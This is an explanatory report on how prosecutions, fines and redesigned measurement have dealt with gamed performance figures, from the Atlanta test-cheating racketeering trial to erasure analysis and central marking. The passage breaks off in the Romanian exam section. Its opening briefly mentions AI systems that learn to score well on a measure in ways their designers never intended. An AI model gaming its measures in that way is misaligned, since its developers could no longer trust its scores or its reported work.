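# Legal sanctions and reforms after the gaming of performance figures: what they changed, and whether they could work on AI systems

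## How is a legal sanction supposed to stop people from gaming a figure?

Metric gaming means raising a performance figure without achieving what the figure is meant to measure. Governments, employers and investors judge schools by test scores, hospitals by waiting times, police forces by recorded crime and companies by reported profits, and they tie money, promotion or survival to the results. Some of the people being judged then find it easier to improve the number than the work. The usual responses to discovered cases are prosecution, fines, rewards for whistleblowers, or a new way of producing the figure. Developers of AI systems have run into a similar problem, because a system that learns to score well on a measure may do so in ways its designers never intended. Whether penalties could help with AI systems depends partly on how penalties work.

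The law covers only some metric gaming. A teacher who changes pupils' wrong answers to right ones on their test sheets, or a hospital clerk who enters a false arrival time, is falsifying records, and prosecutors can pursue that under long-standing laws on fraud, forgery and false statements. If a teacher instead spends the spring drilling the six topics that always come up, the scores may mislead just as badly, but they are the pupils' real scores, so an authority that objects to them has to change the test or the rule. A crackdown on falsification can therefore succeed and still leave the figure worthless if people switch to lawful gaming.

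### When a false figure pays

The standard account of how punishment prevents misconduct comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility (its value to that person, averaged over the possible outcomes) exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Suppose the offence brings a gain G over honest conduct. With probability p the authorities catch and punish the offender, at a cost to the offender of S in money or its equivalent; with probability 1 − p nothing happens. The average outcome is p(G − S) + (1 − p)G, which simplifies to G − pS. For someone indifferent to risk, the law therefore deters the offence when

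G < p × S.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. If a court also takes back the gain, that loss counts as part of S.

Suppose a manager can earn a $10,000 bonus by reporting a false figure, but would lose $100,000 in fines and pay if punished. If the chance of punishment is 5%, the expected penalty is $5,000, so the false figure is still worth $5,000 on average and the threat fails. At 20%, the expected penalty is $20,000, and the manager is better off reporting honestly. The break-even point is 10%, where the expected penalty equals the bonus.

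A legislature could reach the same expected loss of $20,000 by leaving the chance of punishment at 5% and raising the fine to $400,000. In theory, this is cheaper, since investigators and courts cost money and a larger fine costs almost nothing extra to impose. Becker reasoned that if offenders cared only about the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, society would do best to catch almost none of them and punish those few extremely heavily. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with a low chance of capture.

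### Why the chance of being caught counts for more

People with experience of the courts already believed that raising the odds of conviction deterred offenders more than raising the punishment did. Becker could fit this into his model only by assuming that offenders like risk. Someone who likes risk prefers a 5% chance of losing $400,000 to a 20% chance of losing $100,000, although the average loss is the same.

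Later research has largely supported the courts, though not necessarily for Becker's reason. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, reviewed work on police, prison and capital punishment and found that extra police presence consistently deterred crime, while lengthening already long sentences had at most a modest effect. In a later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin argued more narrowly that the likelihood of apprehension is what deters. Punishment also depends on the probabilities of prosecution, conviction and sentence, but almost all the evidence that certainty deters concerns arrest.

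Young people in Florida face much heavier penalties from the day they turn 18, but researchers found no drop in offending at that age that was distinguishable from zero. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on homicide. California's "three strikes" law did lower arrest rates among people who already had two strikes, by about 20%, but it did so by threatening them with 25 years or more in prison, and the cost of imposing those sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast, a randomised experiment that doubled police patrols at crime hot spots cut calls about crime there by 6% to 13%.

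Nagin offers two explanations. Arrest by itself brings censure from friends and family and a loss of standing. For a head teacher or a finance director, whose living depends on reputation, that could easily hurt more than the fine. Severity also has diminishing returns, so the first weeks of a punishment deter far more than the tenth year. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department, adds that offenders know little about the sanctions for specific crimes, and a penalty they haven't heard of can't deter them. The penalty still has to hurt, but it need not be draconian. In a field trial on unpaid court fines, the threat of even a short spell in jail worked when it was imminent and nearly certain.

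The p that matters to a manager's decision is the manager's own guess, which may be far from the true rate. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) cites a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences until drivers worked out that the odds of being stopped were still low, after which offending returned to its old level. It also reports an estimate that a perceived risk below roughly 30% has little or no influence on behaviour. If that held for managers, the 20% chance in the example would fail to deter them even though it satisfies the arithmetic. Tyler concludes that deterrence works, but weakly; in one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk accounted for about 5% of the variation in drug use. He finds it more effective for crimes with an economic motive than for those committed in the heat of the moment, and falsifying a figure for a bonus clearly has an economic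 motive.

Most of this evidence concerns street crime. For companies, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate offending. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single measure that had a significant effect on companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations of measures had a significant effect consistently. An earlier review by an overlapping team, summarised in CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, found no significant effect of punitive sanctions on company-level offending across ten studies. Those studies compared companies at a single point in time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of punishment from the tendency of authorities to punish the worst offenders. The review therefore shows a lack of good evidence that punishing companies works, and is only weak evidence that it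 fails.

### A fine read as a price

A penalty can also increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pickups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. A babysitter then earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Late pickups in those six centres rose from an average of 8 a week per centre to about 16 while the fine was in force, and averaged nearly 19 in the four weeks after the centres dropped it. In the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

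This result is hard to reconcile with Becker's condition. Parents knew that the staff would notice if they were late, so p was 1, and the fine appeared to raise the expected penalty from nothing to 10 shekels. Lateness should have fallen or, at worst, stayed the same.

Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that parents already expected some penalty before the fine. The contract did not mention lateness, and a parent could suspect that too many late arrivals would bring something serious, perhaps the exclusion of the child. The fine showed parents that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. On this account, their estimate of the penalty, S, fell, and removing the fine could not restore the old uncertainty. Many readers have preferred a moral explanation, in which parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now felt that they were buying extra care. If the fine only revealed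 that the penalty was small, a big enough fine would work, and Gneezy and Rustichini thought it easy to imagine that a very large one would end lateness altogether. If the fine removed parents' sense of obligation, a larger one may not make up for that loss.

It is uncertain whether the result holds in other settings. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the design and again saw lateness rise under the fine, then rise further once it ended. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, gave online survey participants a written version of the situation and found the opposite. Participants expected to be late less often under a fine, and their moral view of lateness did not change. What parents did in Haifa is stronger evidence than what survey participants say they would do, but two field studies of one small fine are not enough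 to establish a general rule. The closest parallel to the day-care centres is a company that profits from misreporting even after paying a modest, predictable fine for it.

### Whom a sanction works on

Punishment can prevent misconduct in three ways, and a sanction may work in one way but fail in the others. Specific deterrence discourages the people punished from further misconduct, and general deterrence discourages others who see or hear of the punishment. Incapacitation removes the means to offend. For example, a teacher without a licence cannot alter next year's test papers, even if the punishment did not deter him.

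The evidence for specific deterrence is poor, at least for prison. Nagin concludes that, compared with sanctions such as probation, imprisonment either leaves reoffending unchanged or slightly increases it. Incapacitation has a different weakness. Tyler cites an estimate that locking up offenders lowers the general crime rate by only about 6%, because in most cases someone else takes up the opportunity. Similarly, a dismissed manager's successor inherits the same target and bonus scheme, and so has the same incentive to game the figure unless the dismissal has frightened them.

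After a scandal, authorities can respond in three ways, alone or in combination. They can punish the individuals who recorded the false figure or ordered it, with prison, fines or a ban from the profession. They can punish the organisation, but then shareholders or taxpayers provide the money, and the threat reaches the employees who record the figure only if managers pass it down. Or they can reform the measurement by changing who produces the figure, or how. This may raise the chance of getting caught (p) by making falsehoods easier to spot, or it may give the job of producing the figure to people whose performance it doesn't measure, in which case the reform does not depend on anyone's fear of punishment.

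### Counting misconduct that nobody caught

It is hard to establish whether any of these responses reduced gaming, because the statistics don't record falsification that goes undetected. The number of cases caught doesn't settle the question either. In Becker's model, the number of convictions is the number of offences multiplied by p, the probability that an offence ends in conviction, and a campaign against cheating normally changes both.

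Suppose officials file 1,000 false reports a year and inspectors catch 5% of them, which makes 50 cases. A new inspection unit doubles the detection rate to 10%, and officials respond by cutting their false reports to 700. Recorded cases rise by 40%, to 70, although cheating has fallen by 30%. Halving inspections may likewise halve recorded cases even if officials cheat as much as before. Nagin notes a similar problem with arrest rates, which leave out every offence that someone considered but judged too risky.

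Records of offending by organisations are even less complete. In *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time. They point out that how much offending a study finds depends on whether it uses criminal, civil or administrative records. Much offending never appears in any of these records; by one estimate, only about a third of corporate frauds come to light.

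Better evidence requires a way of checking the truth that does not depend on the enforcement agency. A comparison group of similar people or organisations that did not face the new sanction shows what would have happened without it. The figures themselves can also reveal falsification, for instance when suspiciously many readings fall just inside a legal limit. The strongest evidence comes from having someone with no stake in the result repeat the measurement.

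Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to submit yearly pollution audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. The regulator chose each of these plants' auditors at random and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

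Auditors reported that 7% of plants still under the old system exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%, according to a summary of the results by Duflo and colleagues. The auditors placed nearly three-quarters of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% belonged. On paper, the regulator had always been able to punish a dishonest auditor severely, by revoking the auditor's certification and voiding their other reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors had probably skipped some of the tests.

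The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement cannot be explained simply by the system attracting more honest people. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites, which had the most to lose from accurate readings. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the random allocation, the pay and the repeat visits. The reform did not eliminate false reporting, since reported readings still bunched a little below the limit.

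## Why were Atlanta teachers tried as racketeers, and what did the trial achieve?

Atlanta Public Schools, a district of about 50,000 pupils in the US state of Georgia, reported remarkable gains in test scores during the 2000s. Staff had produced many of them by correcting pupils' answer sheets. Georgia prosecuted 35 people under a law best known for its use against organised crime. A jury convicted 11 of them in 2015, years after most of the cheating had ended.

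### Targets and erasers

Beverly Hall became superintendent in 1999 and gave every school yearly targets, based mainly on Georgia's annual multiple-choice exam. Each target set the percentage of pupils who had to meet the state's standard and the percentage who had to exceed it, and it rose every year. If 60% of last year's fourth graders had met the standard in maths, this year's might need to reach 63%, although they were different children. In their 2011 report to the governor, *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, Wilson, Bowers and Hyde noted that cheating made the targets still harder to meet. One year's false scores became the next year's starting point, so staff had to cheat more to show any improvement.

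Schools that met 70% of their targets earned a bonus of $50 to $2,000 for every employee, from bus drivers to the principal. Hall collected tens of thousands of dollars over the years. Principals who missed their targets for three years could expect to lose their posts, and Hall replaced 90% of principals during her tenure. Many principals passed the pressure on to their staff, and one made a teacher whose students had low scores crawl under a table at a staff meeting. The investigators thought the bonuses gave staff "little incentive to cheat" and that people cheated because they feared dismissal and public humiliation.

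At Parks Middle School, a teacher admitted to slitting open the plastic around the test booklets with a razor blade, copying them and resealing the wrapping with a lighter. Once the pupils had taken the test, he spent an hour or two a day changing their answers. The testing coordinator would not have allowed this, so the principal once took him out for a "retirement lunch". The teacher photographed the coordinator's office beforehand so that he could put everything back in its place. In the principal's first year, the share of eighth graders meeting the maths standard rose from 24% to 86%. Staff elsewhere made answer keys on transparent sheets so that they could change answers faster. Some teachers cheated during the exam itself, by pointing to answers or changing their tone of voice when they read out the right one.

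### How the state found out

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution had questioned Atlanta's scores as early as 2001, when almost half of the district's elementary schools posted gains of 30 percentage points or more in at least one subject and grade. The district credited better teaching. In December 2008, the newspaper published a new analysis of improbable gains, and a state agency began counting wrong answers that had been erased and corrected. On the spring 2009 exam, 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools had suspiciously high counts in more than a fifth of their classes. Only 54 of the roughly 1,800 such schools in the rest of Georgia did.

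District leaders had received much more direct warnings. According to the Georgia Court of Appeals' 2017 ruling in *Cotman v. The State*, reproduced on FindLaw, an investigator working for the district concluded in 2006 that staff at Parks had cheated, and Hall took no action. Several employees who reported cheating lost their jobs or were demoted. The state rejected the findings of a commission Hall assembled, and in August 2010 the governor appointed three special investigators.

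Wilson and colleagues found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 educators, including 38 principals, and 82 of the 178 confessed. The governor had told the investigators that teachers who testified honestly should not be prosecuted, which helps explain why so few of those named appeared in criminal court.

### From a changed answer to racketeering

In March 2013 the state indicted 35 people, including Hall. The central charge was conspiracy to violate Georgia's Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, or RICO.

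Prosecutors based the racketeering charge on ordinary crimes. A pupil's answer sheet was a state document, so changing it could count as making a false writing. Lying to investigators was a separate offence. The racketeering act lists both, along with theft, as racketeering crimes. Two or more listed crimes form a "pattern of racketeering activity" if they are related, for instance by sharing a purpose, a method or participants.

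To break the act, a person also had to acquire money or other property through the pattern of crimes, or take part through it in the affairs of an enterprise, in this case the school system. The act covered conspiracy too, so someone who knowingly joined a plan to commit at least two of the listed crimes could be guilty without having altered an answer sheet.

Prosecutors argued that the defendants had conspired to obtain public money, because false scores had brought them bonuses and raises. In *Jordan v. The State*, Presiding Judge Barnes (2025) described evidence that Tabeeka Jordan, an assistant principal, had asked two retired teachers to correct answer sheets in 2008 and 2009. She later received a bonus of only $500. Prosecutors treated the altered sheets as false writings and the bonus as theft. The jury acquitted her of both as separate crimes but convicted her of the conspiracy.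 The appeal court upheld the conviction because an acquittal on one charge does not undo a conviction on another.

However, the case did not depend entirely on the money. The trial judge told jurors they could convict if the defendants had conspired to break the act in either of the two ways, and one of these, conducting an enterprise's affairs through a pattern of crimes, does not require personal profit. This mattered because the state's own investigators doubted that the bonuses had motivated anyone.

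The racketeering charge let prosecutors pursue managers as well as the people who changed test answers. Tamara Cotman, who supervised a group of schools, was one of the 11 convicted. The evidence was that she had ignored reports of cheating and punished the employees who made them. The charge also carried 5 to 20 years in prison, a fine, or both. Under Georgia's general conspiracy law, the maximum would have been half the sentence for the intended crime. Cotman and a teacher, Angela Williamson, argued on appeal that the judge should have used the more lenient law, but they lost.

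### Eleven convictions, two prison terms

Twenty-one of the 35 pleaded guilty, and 14 of them testified at the trial. Hall denied the charges but was too ill to stand trial, and she died of breast cancer in March 2015. Another defendant died too. The trial of the remaining 12 opened in September 2014. On 1 April 2015, the jury convicted 11 of them and acquitted one, a teacher (Mitchell, 2015, *Atlanta Educators Convicted in Test-Cheating Trial*).

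Judge Jerry Baxter gave the harshest sentences to defendants who had refused a deal, according to *Stiff Sentences for Convicted Atlanta Educators Shock Many* (Mitchell, 2015). The table uses that article and FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta Public Schools cheating scandal*, which covers what happened to the sentences up to 2024.

| Defendants | Original sentence | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three regional directors | 7 years in prison, 13 on probation | Prison terms cut to 3 years; one director went to prison in 2018, two avoided it in 2024 |
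| A teacher | 2 years in prison, 3 on probation | Went to prison in 2018 |
| An assistant principal | 2 years in prison, 3 on probation | Lost her appeal in 2025 |
| A principal | 1 year in prison, 4 on probation | Lost her appeal in 2021; prison term replaced by probation in 2022 |
| Two teachers and a testing coordinator | 1 year in prison, 4 on probation | Avoided prison in 2024 |
| A testing coordinator | 6 months of weekends in jail, 5 years on probation | Had accepted a deal and given up his appeal |
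| A teacher | A year of night-time home confinement, 5 years on probation | Had accepted a deal and given up her appeal |

Under the 2024 agreements, five of the six people still appealing apologised to the children of Atlanta and gave up their appeals, and in return the state dropped their prison terms. Their convictions, probation and community service remained. Baxter called some of the apologies "a little squishy" and said the matter should have ended ten years earlier. Much of the delay came from a dispute over whether a court-appointed lawyer for all six could withdraw because of a conflict of interest. Education Week (2023) reported that no appeal court had reversed any of the convictions. Jordan, the sixth, lost her appeal in May 2025.

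Nine of the 11 had received prison terms, but only two had begun serving them by the time of the agreements. Job loss was a far more common punishment. About 150 educators resigned, retired or lost their appeals against dismissal.

### What the cheating cost pupils

Prosecutors and the judge justified the severity largely by the harm to children. Baxter said at sentencing that this was "not a victimless crime", and that some pupils whom schools had promoted on false scores had ended up in jail. *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011), published by the Office of Governor Nathan Deal, reported that thousands of pupils missed remedial teaching because of inflated scores.

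The best evidence suggests that the harm was smaller than in Baxter's account, though still serious. *The Long-Run Effects of Teacher Cheating on Student Outcomes* (Sass, Apperson and Bueno, 2015), a study for the district, estimated that staff had changed the answers of 7,064 pupils in 2009. It counted a pupil as affected if the answer sheet had more wrong-to-right changes than 95% of sheets had in 2013, when cheating appeared to have ended. It then compared these pupils' later results with those of pupils with similar backgrounds and similar scores in 2010, the first year with widespread monitoring.

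The affected pupils fell behind in reading and English by roughly a quarter to a half of what a middle-school pupil normally learns in a year. In maths, those who had been in first or second grade in 2009 also fell behind, but older pupils generally did not. Attendance fell by about one day a year at most, and behaviour hardly changed.

These estimates could overstate or understate the harm. Teachers mostly changed the answers of weaker pupils, who might have fallen further behind anyway, and the comparison may not fully adjust for that. But matching pupils on their 2010 scores leaves out any harm that years of cheating had done by then. Mitchell (2015) reported in *Cheating Scandal Drove Enrollment in Atlanta Charters, Study Finds* that Black pupils were disproportionately affected.

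### The argument over the prosecution

Harm to pupils would justify some punishment, but not necessarily criminal punishment. Gerald Griggs, Williamson's lawyer, argued that the educators should have lost their licences and nothing more. But it would have been difficult to leave the matter to employers, because the district had spent years dismissing complaints and, in several cases, had fired the people who made them. One teacher told investigators that the district "is run like the mob", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2011). This history supports an outside investigation and charges against the managers who enforced the silence. It is a weaker reason for treating classroom teachers as racketeers, since the state could have charged them with making false statements instead.

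Pressure from above is at best a partial excuse for cheating, since many teachers worked under the same targets and some risked their careers to report it. But the pressure does affect how blame should be divided. The woman prosecutors called the ringleader never faced a jury, while some of her most junior employees did.

The treatment of those who confessed is harder to defend. The two retired teachers who altered the sheets for Jordan first lied to investigators, then admitted it and received immunity. Jordan got a two-year prison term. Prosecutors often offer leniency in return for testimony against a superior, and without such deals they might have had no case against her. But an innocent person with nothing to confess can then fare worse than a guilty one who cooperates.

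Critics believe this happened to Shani Robinson, a first-grade teacher. The education historian Diane Ravitch wrote that Robinson could have had her charges dropped by confessing or naming someone else, and that she had no motive to cheat because first-grade scores carried no consequences for teachers. The lack of consequences is a doubtful defence of first-grade teachers in general. Sass and colleagues found that first and second graders in suspect schools gave far fewer correct initial answers in 2010, once monitors were present, so staff had probably been helping children of that age, though this isn't evidence of what Robinson herself did. The jury convicted her, and in 2024 she had to choose between apologising and risking a year in prison, so her apology is poor evidence either way.

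### Whether the trial deterred anyone

Daniel Domenech, who headed a national association of school superintendents, said after the sentencing that the case "will be a deterrent". Pedro Noguera, an education professor at New York University, expected cheating to continue because lawmakers had not reconsidered the role of testing. Neither had data on how teachers behaved afterwards.

In Atlanta, the largest fall in cheating came before the criminal case. At Parks, the share of classes with suspicious erasures dropped from 89.5% in 2009 to 4% in 2010, and it also fell steeply at most other suspect schools. By the 2010 exam, the state had published its erasure counts, ordered the district to investigate and sent monitors to some schools. The governor appointed the special investigators only after that exam, and the indictments came three years after it. Test scores also fell, which suggests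 that staff had not switched to cheating methods that leave no erasures.

One principal's move between schools suggests that the monitors helped prevent cheating. Wilson and colleagues found direct evidence that he had coordinated cheating at Cook Elementary, where 40.7% of classes looked suspicious in 2009. The district then transferred him to BEST Academy, which had no monitors in 2010 because its earlier results had raised no concern. The share of suspicious classes there rose from 3.9% to 19.4%, while at Cook, which had monitors and a new principal, it fell to 5%. We can't tell from a single transfer how much of the difference was due to the monitors and how much to the principal, but the publicity alone evidently did not stop cheating at his new school.

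This fits the earlier evidence that the chance of being caught matters more than the size of the penalty. Staff who cheated were often protecting their jobs. A $500 bonus alone would not have been worth even a small risk of two years in prison. Staff also had little reason to expect punishment. One of the retired teachers at Jordan's school agreed to help after the other told her that cheating went on everywhere and nothing would happen to them. Fear of prosecution may have helped keep cheating low after 2011, but the trial cannot have caused the fall in cheating, which came more than four years before it opened.

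There is less evidence from other districts. *Investigators Allege Test Tampering in Second Georgia District* (Samuels, 2011) reported that the same investigators had found cheating in at least 11 of 26 schools in Dougherty County, but again on the 2009 exam. By the time of the verdict, a group critical of standardised testing had documented cases in 40 states over five years. Those are only the cases that were discovered, mostly before anyone could have reacted to the trial, so they cannot show whether cheating later rose or fell.

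To measure the trial's effect on other teachers, researchers would need to compare similar districts where staff had and had not heard of it, but national news coverage left few districts where they had not. During the same years, districts were also training staff in exam rules, hiring companies to look for suspicious results and moving tests online. Even a clear national decline in cheating after April 2015 could have come from any of those changes.

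## Can statistical checks and redesigned exams stop test cheating?

Statistical checks such as the erasure count in Atlanta can find cheating without anyone reporting it, but only if the cheating leaves a trace in the data. Redesigned exams can make scores harder to falsify.

### Counting erasures

A scanner can detect the faint mark left by an erased answer. Analysts then count the changes from wrong to right, which raise a score. Georgia's Governor's Office of Student Achievement (GOSA) used this method to audit a 2008 retest for fifth graders. According to GOSA's *Comprehensive Audit Report* (2009), pupils in the comparison group averaged 0.75 wrong-to-right changes each, while the averages in five suspect schools ranged from 1.77 to 15.19.

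On the spring 2009 exam, GOSA flagged every class whose count was at least three standard deviations above the state average for its grade and subject, after adjusting for class size. The standard deviation measures how widely results normally spread around their average. Suppose pupils across the state average 2 wrong-to-right changes, with a standard deviation of 3. Class averages vary less than individual pupils do, because unusual pupils partly cancel out. For classes of 25, the standard deviation of the class average is 3 ÷ √25, or 0.6. A class that averages 6.44 changes per pupil is then

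(6.44 − 2) ÷ 0.6 = 7.4

standard deviations above the mean. This is close to the 7.396 of a classroom that GOSA used as an example in a guide to its data. If erasures followed the bell-shaped normal distribution and pupils made them independently, chance would produce a class this extreme less than once in ten trillion.

Real pupils don't meet those conditions. A child who skips a line on the answer sheet and later moves 30 answers into the right rows could add 1.2 to the class average, which is two standard deviations in this example. A teacher who tells everyone to check their work might raise the count for the whole class. An extreme count can therefore rule out luck, but it doesn't prove that anyone cheated or identify who changed the answers.

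Chance also produces some flags when a state checks enough classes. GOSA expected fewer than 0.15% of results to exceed three standard deviations by chance. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the 2009 analysis covered 152,986 classrooms, so chance could account for up to about 230 flags. The state flagged about 4%, or roughly 6,000. Chance can't explain most of those flags, but an official who treated each one as proof could have accused a couple of hundred teachers whose results were only bad luck.

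Flags are more convincing when many occur in one school. Kathleen Mathers, who ran GOSA, says in The Hechinger Report's *In Georgia, test answer erasures triggered criminal probe* that the state was not accusing every flagged school, but that such pervasive erasures don't "happen in nature". By 2016 the state also checked for innocent explanations before it opened an inquiry. The checks in GOSA's *Milestone Erasure Analysis* (2016) included whether a few pupils made most of the erasures and whether the flagged classes had different supervisors.

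Flagging suspicious classes does nothing to stop cheating unless someone investigates them. The Hechinger Report found that more than 15% of public schools in Washington, D.C., had enough flagged classes in 2008 to fall into Georgia's category of "severe concern", but the authorities investigated none of those schools that year.

### What Chicago's answers revealed

Erasure counts also miss a teacher who whispers the answer. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating in Chicago without seeing any answer sheets, using pupils' recorded answers to every question on the city's yearly reading and maths tests for grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000.

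They first looked for large gains that vanished the next year. Pupils keep much of what a good teacher taught them, but they can't keep knowledge they never had. Let r₁ be the rank of a class's score gain this year, from 0 for the lowest in the city to 1 for the highest, and r₂ the rank of the same pupils' gain next year. The indicator is

r₁² + (1 − r₂)².

A class at 0.95 this year whose pupils drop to 0.10 next year scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If those pupils make a middling gain instead, the class scores 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15.

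The second indicator was a suspicious pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to correct the same run of questions on many answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to give each answer, based on the pupil's background and past and future scores, and then searched every class for the least likely block of identical answers. Fifteen pupils in a weak class giving the same correct answers to the last five questions is much stranger than ten bright pupils getting the first five right, because the early questions are usually easy. The indicator also took account of how similar the answers were across the whole test, and whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

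An honest class may have suspicious answers or extreme swings in scores by chance, but rarely both. Across most of the city's classes, the two indicators were weakly related. Among classes with the most suspicious answers, however, the share with extreme swings rose sharply. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating and estimated that cheating affected at least 4% to 5% of classes each year. They assumed that the weak relationship would have continued among the most suspicious classes if nobody had cheated.

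To see how often the method erred, they altered real answers to imitate cheating and good teaching. When a simulated cheat corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, the method caught only 4% of cases. With six answers corrected for half the class, it caught more than half. When good teaching produced gains of that size, the method wrongly flagged the teacher 2% of the time.

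When most teachers are honest, even a 2% error rate can put many of them under suspicion. Suppose 1,000 classes make gains that large and teachers cheated in 50 of them. A check that catches half the cheating and wrongly flags 2% of the other 950 classes would flag 25 classes where teachers cheated and 19 where they didn't.

A retest can help distinguish cheating from real gains. In spring 2002, Chicago retested more than 100 classes a few weeks after the exam, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The classes that Jacob and Levitt considered most likely to have cheated had gained 28.8 points in reading over the year, about twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest, their gain shrank to 12.6. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept their gains, with 20.6 points on the first test and 21.1 on the second. The school system used the results to start disciplinary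 action against a number of staff, but the study did not track whether cheating then declined.

### What the states adopted

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed testing officials in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., for *K-12 Education* (2013). Of these 51 jurisdictions, 33 used erasure analysis and 28 looked for unusual gains or losses in scores. Over the previous two school years, 33 had confirmed at least one case of cheating by school staff, and 32 had thrown out scores because of suspected or confirmed cheating.

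Fewer jurisdictions took basic precautions, and only six barred teachers from supervising their own class's exam. In Chicago, teachers who supervised their own class were about 50% more likely to cheat, but the city allowed this only in third grade, so the comparison may partly reflect the children's age. GAO relied on officials' descriptions of their policies and did not check whether schools followed them.

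A newspaper survey reported by eSchool News found that most states still let districts investigate themselves, even after this had gone badly in Atlanta. *A Review of State Test Security Laws in 2013* (2014) found many laws meant to prevent breaches but few that specified how to detect or investigate them. The federal Education Department's inspector general later called for annual assurances that test procedures were working as intended.

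Twenty-eight states used computer-based tests at the time of the GAO survey, and 47 were due to do so by the 2014–15 school year. These tests leave no paper answer sheets for staff to alter after hours, as they did in Atlanta, and software can log each changed answer and when it changed. But a teacher can still point to the right answer on the screen, and GAO warned that computers brought their own security risks.

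The switch also makes it harder to tell whether cheating is declining. Georgia flagged about 4% of elementary and middle school classes in 2009 and less than 2% in 2014. Flags probably fell partly because there was less cheating, but staff who knew about the erasure counts could also have turned to methods that leave no erasures. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that flags fell in high schools between 2013 and 2014, as the state had expected, because more pupils were taking the exams on computers.

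### New York takes marking away from the school

Pupils in New York State must pass the Regents exams to graduate from high school. For years, teachers marked their own school's papers, including the essays. The rules required a second marking of any maths or science paper that scored from 60 to 64, just below the usual pass mark of 65. Scores bunched so heavily at the pass mark that pupils taking the history exam were 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education.

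Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, measured the bunching in New York City. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores further from the pass marks and used it to predict how many pupils would have fallen just short under impartial marking. They estimated that between 2004 and 2010 teachers raised about 44% of the scores that would have been near misses, or roughly 6% of all core exams.

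In February 2011 the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of the bunching, and in May the state banned re-marking. In 2012 the city piloted central marking, in which teachers from other schools marked the papers, and by June 2013 all schools had adopted it. The table gives Dee and colleagues' estimates of the share of near misses that teachers raised to a pass.

| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
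|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, after the ban on re-marking | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | About zero | About zero |

The fall in 2011 could be due to the ban, the bad publicity or both. The evidence for central marking is clearer. All the schools had been through the same scandal and worked under the same ban, and officials had not used a formula to choose the pilot schools, yet score inflation disappeared in 2012 only where outsiders did the marking. Dee and colleagues could not tell whether central marking would have been enough without the earlier ban.

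The teachers do not appear to have acted for personal gain. They inflated scores about as often in schools that had met their federal targets as in schools that had not, and no more often where staff could earn bonuses for results. Dee and colleagues think that most wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. With so little to gain, the teachers might have stopped under a modest but credible threat. But a prosecutor would have struggled to prove that one extra point on an essay was a lie. Central marking removed the need for such proof by giving the job to people who didn't know the pupils.

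Some pupils lost a diploma as a result. Dee and colleagues compared pupils near the pass mark with those safely above it, before and after the reforms. They found that an inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, and that about 1,000 fewer pupils in the city would have graduated each year without inflation. Other pupils benefited from failing, because they studied more and passed later. Inflation reduced the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 percentage points, though that estimate is imprecise.

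### Cameras and threats in Romania

Romania's school-leaving exam, the Baccalaureate, largely determines who can go to university. Pupils often pooled money to bribe supervisors to let them cheat, and some families paid examiners privately for higher marks. In 2010, anti-corruption investigators revealed that teachers had handed out batches of identical answers.

The following year, the government threatened corrupt teachers with dismissal and prison, and barred pupils caught cheating from retaking the exam for at least a year. Many trials over the 2010 exam made the threats believable. The government also urged counties to install cameras in exam centres. Twenty-five of the 42 counties did so in 2011, and the rest had to follow in 2012. *Fighting Corruption in Education* (Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut, 2017) used this difference in timing to compare how results changed in counties with and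 without cameras.

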